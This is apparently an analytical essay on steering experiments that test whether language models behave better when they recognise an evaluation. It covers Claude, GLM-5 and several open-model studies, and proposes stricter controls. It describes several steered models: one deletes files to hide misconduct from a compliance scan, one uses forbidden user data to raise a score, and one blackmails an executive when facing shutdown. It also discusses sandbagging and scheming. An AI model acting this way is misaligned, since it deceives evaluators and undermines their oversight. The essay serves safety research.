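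The researchers then steered against each direction, at every token, while the model worked through scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave. In one, company emails showed that a compliance scan would soon uncover the model's misconduct, and that the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything. When steered against the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

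| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, highest rate when steered | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots (staged temptations) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. Only some of the directions led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features, matched in length to the other SAE directions. These reduced mentions of a test less than the 14 directions did and produced no misaligned actions.

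This control is evidence against the idea that any push of that size would make the model misbehave, but ten features are a small sample. Even if none of them has an effect, up to 26% of all such features could have one, at 95% confidence. If the true figure were 10%, all ten controls would have no effect about 35% of the time, while at least one of 14 irrelevant directions would lead to misconduct about 77% of the time. More than one direction had an effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

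The choice of strength is a weaker point. Anthropic tuned it ad hoc to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the text, then used the strength that suited the chosen features for the controls too. The directions from prompt pairs also varied in length, so the random features didn't match them. One of these directions led the model to delete the files.

Anthropic found it reassuring that the steered model still did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, however, the two models differed by only two or three prompts out of 100. A measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%, so the steered model could easily be as bad as Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. The difference on research sabotage is much clearer.

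The researchers also asked whether the model uses these features when nobody is steering it. They analysed 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned a test too often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It also took the unchanged result on financial crimes as a sign that awareness isn't the only reason for this behaviour.

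### Competence, disturbance and direct effects

Steering may have made the model reason worse. Anthropic raises this possibility in the case of the deleted files, because the model usually reasons aloud before such an action and this time did not. The system card also suggests that the model entered a mode in which it took every available action without considering the ethics. The researchers excluded garbled responses, but this removes only the cases where steering did the most damage.

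Poor reasoning doesn't explain all the examples. In one audit, the model had access to user data marked "do not use". When researchers steered against the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model evidently still understood the rule, because it wrote that using the data would violate the policy, but it used the data anyway to get a better score.

Another explanation, that a direction acts on safety behaviour directly, is harder to exclude. Steering against a direction that mixes "this is a test" with "behave ethically" would reduce both, even if neither affects the other. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad behaviour and the SAE features don't seem to encode ethics. However, the difference between two activations contains everything that differs between them, whether or not the prompts mention it. *Disentangling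 Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which steering vectors for diverse properties changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, because the vectors overlapped with a direction for refusal.

Finally, many different interventions may change the behaviour. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* studies Gemma 3 12B, an open model that blackmails an executive about two-thirds of the time when it faces shutdown in a particular scenario. The study reports that steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction made blackmail more or less frequent. If a direction for emotion can do this, a change in blackmail is weak evidence that the steered direction represents an evaluation.

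### Books on shelves

In 2026, AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with published weights, in a scenario that gives it an opportunity for blackmail. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated summary of the team's post, the controls included directions from sentence pairs unrelated to evaluations. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top shelf or the bottom shelf.

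The book direction reportedly changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a direction made from contrasts between evaluation and deployment. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it often mentioned an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. Smith gives no percentages, so it is unclear how closely the effects matched.

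The team monitored the model's scores on mathematics and tool use, which makes a general collapse in ability less likely. But the result is a serious problem for the claim that the evaluation directions are special. If an arbitrary pair of sentences can have the same effect, the test of the evaluation direction has a high false pass rate against the rival explanation that many directions would produce that effect.

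The result is less damaging to the claim that awareness improves behaviour. The book direction changed both how often the model mentioned an evaluation and how often it resorted to blackmail, as the claim predicts. The direction may have changed the model's awareness by accident, in which case it wasn't a control that lacked the claimed content. Or it may have changed something else that affected both behaviours, such as how carefully the model reasoned. Some other results fit the simple account poorly. One direction could reduce both mentions of an evaluation and misconduct in the responses that didn't mention one. A stronger push also sometimes reversed the effect of a weaker one.

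Several differences could explain the contrast with Sonnet 4.5, where ten random features produced no misconduct. The models and scenarios differed, and the AISI team steered at all layers at once. Its controls came from sentence pairs, as some of its evaluation directions did, whereas Anthropic's controls were SAE features. The AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but it wants more evidence before anyone relies on those experiments for safety claims.

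### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the steering on later models, with different results. For Claude Opus 4.5, it used SAE features and pairs of prompts, some from academic research. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Ivanov, steering against the "testing versus conversation" direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour during automated audits.

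Hua thinks, though without much confidence, that the Opus 4.5 result means this model's good behaviour depends less on awareness. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its honeypots, and had instead trained the model to reason carefully about the implications of its answers in ordinary chats. But Hua points out that Anthropic steered only at the middle layer and that the model still sometimes mentioned a test, so the steering may have left much of the model's awareness in place.

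This is another case of the Duhem problem, and a positive control would help. If the same procedure, at the same strength, changed a behaviour known to depend on awareness in Opus 4.5, then the small effect on misconduct would be informative. Without such a control, a small effect doesn't refute the claim, even though a large one would support it.

Hua would be more confident if steering brought mentions of a test down to zero. A commenter objects that this might only make the model less likely to say it had recognised a test, while it still acted on that recognition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, give some support to this objection. In six open models, they found a direction that distinguished evaluation prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a prompt's score along this direction only weakly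 predicted whether the model would mention an evaluation. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

The correlation may be low partly because these models seldom mentioned an evaluation. At least 93.9% of each model's responses received the lowest score. Steering along the direction did change how often the models mentioned one. The number of mentions is therefore a poor measure of how much awareness remains.

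### Awareness that researchers put there

To test whether steering can remove the influence of awareness, researchers can create a model that they know is influenced by it. Hua and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026). As a harmless sign of awareness, they chose the habit of writing Python code with type hints, which are optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds.

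The researchers first trained the model on documents saying that it used type hints during evaluations but not in deployment, and that it recognised that a certain cue always meant a test. They then trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings. Afterwards, the model wrote them more often in evaluations than in deployment. When the researchers steered it towards deployment, it behaved as if it were deployed, even with the cue in the prompt.

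They had made the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so it couldn't have captured the link between evaluations and type hints that the training created. According to Heidari and colleagues, who reused the method, the vector came from 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

Type hints have no connection with ethics or refusal, so a direct effect on safety behaviour can't explain the result. A loss of competence could explain it, since a damaged model might drop an optional habit. But Hua reports that in the same project, steering the opposite way produced the evaluation behaviour in deployment, which damage is unlikely to do. The experiment comes much closer than the honeypots to isolating the path from awareness to behaviour.

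The experiment by Hua and colleagues shows that the method can succeed when the claim is true. It doesn't show how often the method would appear to succeed when the claim is false. Measuring that would require models that behave well for reasons unrelated to awareness. The planted habit may also be simpler than whatever a frontier model acquires in ordinary training. Hua and colleagues designed the training to mimic a natural process, but they gave the model a written description of the link they wanted it to learn.

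### How much of the effect passes through awareness

Even in a model that does respond to awareness, an intervention can change behaviour in two ways:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through awareness} + \text{direct effect}.$$

The first term is the mediated effect. Only this term supports the claim, but an experiment that measures only behaviour gives the sum.

Feng and colleagues estimated some of the separate effects of an intervention on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The intervention suppressed stated awareness of being tested, but it also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Losing those statements explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals, and refusals fell even in responses that wouldn't have mentioned a test. A component that acted directly on refusal explained about half of the fall.

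If the shares are additive, about 40 to 45% remains. This remainder may pass through awareness that the model doesn't put into words, or through something else. Feng and colleagues found that an internal measure of unstated awareness also fell, but they caution that this indicates less awareness only if the measure is valid.

The direct half may or may not count against the claim. Feng and colleagues found awareness and refusal combined in the same parts of the network. If those parts become active because the model has recognised a test, their contribution to refusal could be how recognition makes the model safer. If they also promote refusal when nothing suggests a test, suppressing them would reduce refusals in deployment too, and the drop would be weak evidence about evaluations. The division in one open model doesn't carry over to Claude, but it shows that a large direct effect is plausible.

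*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness and found that the effects varied in direction as well as size. *Do LLMs comply differently during tests*, a post about the same work, reports that steering QwQ towards awareness raised its compliance with harmful tasks presented as real from 36.2% to 56.3%. The post suggests that the model may have concluded that nothing was at stake in a test.

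One study made the model more compliant by increasing awareness, and the other did so by reducing it. Different prompts and methods may explain this. Still, unless researchers say beforehand which result they expect and why, a claim that awareness can make a model either more or less compliant fits both results, which is the flaw Popper saw in Adler's theory.

### Why a model would behave differently in a test

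If recognition does change behaviour, the most worrying explanation is scheming, in which a model hides lasting goals of its own to avoid correction. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that the model may instead be giving AI researchers the behaviour they seem to want or find interesting. They conclude that current probing and steering methods can't distinguish between these two explanations.

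Their probing experiment compared responses written under two conditions. In the monitored condition, they told the model in the prompt that the conversation might be used for training, and in the other they told it that the conversation was private. Features related to ratings differed most and were 75% more active in the monitored condition. Features related to getting caught were more active overall but differed by only 7%. On the face of it, this favours sycophancy over scheming.

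The evidence is limited because the researchers measured these features in GPT-OSS-20B, which read the responses but hadn't written them. The features may describe the text better than they describe what produced it. The researchers also chose the features by their activity on five prompts per group, so they might have chosen other features with different prompts.

A sycophantic model could do well in tests and badly elsewhere, and so could a scheming one. For judging whether test results carry over to deployment, the difference between the two matters less than whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. The difference matters more for deciding what to do about that effect. Anthropic also mentions a more benign explanation, that recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

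### A plan to end on "rabbit"

A claim about rhyming is much less important for safety, but it has survived more demanding interventions. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the model had represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it began the second line. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they activated a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green".

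Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6. They took a written description of the model's state at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state at that line break only. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

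The steering worked only about half the time, but it is better evidence than a rise in misconduct from 0% to 8%, because a couplet would hardly ever end in "mouse" if a rival explanation were true. Suppose an irrelevant push would produce one of the two words at the end of the line once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure). A 50% success rate is then 500 times what this rival predicts. Even if the researchers had tried ten strengths and kept the best, the false pass rate would be at most 1%, and the success rate would still be at least 50 times as high.

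For the honeypots, the prediction was only that misconduct would become more common. If an irrelevant direction had a 30% chance of causing that, the ratio couldn't exceed about 3, however reliable the effect was. The words "mouse" and "house" also appear several words after the intervention, so only raising their logits at the line break wouldn't put them at the end of the next line.

Another plausible explanation is that the edited state makes mice the subject of the verse without fixing the last word. This would explain completions such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", where the intended word comes too early. Counting the word's positions over many poems would separate the two accounts, because the word should appear at the end if the model plans the rhyme, but could appear anywhere if only the subject has changed. Lindsey and colleagues' "green" is harder to explain as a change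 of subject, since the rest of the line had to lead up to it.

The failures aren't strong evidence against planning either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have steered at the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the conversion from words to activations may have been too imprecise.

### A severe test of the evaluation claim

Testing the claim about evaluations requires predictions as specific as "mouse". Researchers can get some by choosing situations in which rival interpretations lead to different predictions. The table assumes scenarios in which misconduct occurs sometimes but not always, so that its rate can increase or decrease.

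| Test | Awareness improves behaviour | The direction acts directly on safety behaviour | Steering damages reasoning | Many directions would do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer against awareness where the model already takes the situation as real | Little change | More misconduct | More misconduct | More misconduct |
| Steer towards awareness | Less misconduct | Less misconduct | No improvement | No consistent direction |
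| Steer against awareness and measure a harmless habit linked to evaluations | The habit fades | No change | It may fade | It may fade |
| Make the same scenario more believable, without steering | More misconduct | No change | No change | No change |

The first test is probably the most useful. If the model doesn't suspect an evaluation, there is no awareness to remove, so only the rival interpretations predict that the intervention will make its behaviour worse. A model may suspect an evaluation without mentioning it, because such mentions agree only loosely with internal signals of awareness. Researchers could therefore use real conversations, or tasks for which several independent measures detect no awareness.

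The last test changes the prompt instead of steering the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open models depends on how plausible the task is, and that removing instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. Baek and colleagues found that models were 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to suspect an evaluation when the text was written in the style of an AI researcher. Such changes also alter the task, so each needs a comparison in which the wording changes equally but awareness doesn't. A commenter on Hua's post suggests starting from real user requests and turning each into a closely matched test.

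Changing the prompt would also avoid the possibility that the model detects the steering and infers that it is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to detect when a vector had been added to their activations, and the best reached 95.5% on concepts not used in training. Because these models were trained to detect steering, the result isn't evidence that frontier models do so without such training.

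Researchers could test a more specific prediction about how the model responds to a test's perceived purpose. The AISI team tried directions that contrasted a test of safety with a test of capability, and early results suggested that these directions affected behaviour at least as much as the usual ones. If the model adapts to the perceived purpose, steering towards "capability" should make it work harder at the task, and steering towards "safety" should make it more cautious. General damage wouldn't produce that pattern. Researchers would still need to rule out a direct link between the word "safety" and caution, perhaps by describing the two purposes without such words.

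For every direction, researchers should ask separately whether it detects a test, whether steering along it changes how the model interprets the situation, and whether it predicts the behaviour in unsteered runs. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* takes this approach to deliberate underperformance in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction distinguished evaluation from deployment framing with an AUROC of about 0.81, but this alone didn't show that it caused the underperformance.

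The controls should include many directions from unrelated sentence pairs, like the one about the bookshelf, as well as random SAE features. They should disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does, and go through the same search over layers and strengths. If none of 59 such controls matched the real direction, the upper bound on the false pass rate would be 5%. Researchers should also measure how much each control changes awareness, since the bookshelf direction may have changed it considerably.

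The researchers could estimate the false pass rate against a direct effect by training two versions of a model to behave equally well in tests. One would behave well only when it recognised a test, like the model with the type hints, and the other would behave well everywhere. If the full procedure made the second version misbehave as much as the first, the same result in a frontier model would be no evidence for the claim.

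Studying rare behaviour also requires far more scenarios than Anthropic used. A researcher needs about 860 independent scenarios in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate of misconduct from a 0.5% rate at the 5% significance level. Reworded versions of the same few stories would not count as independent. Only the developer can run most of these experiments on a closed model, so outside evaluators would need either access to the model's internals or an agreement that the developer will carry out a plan the evaluators have fixed in advance and publish every result.
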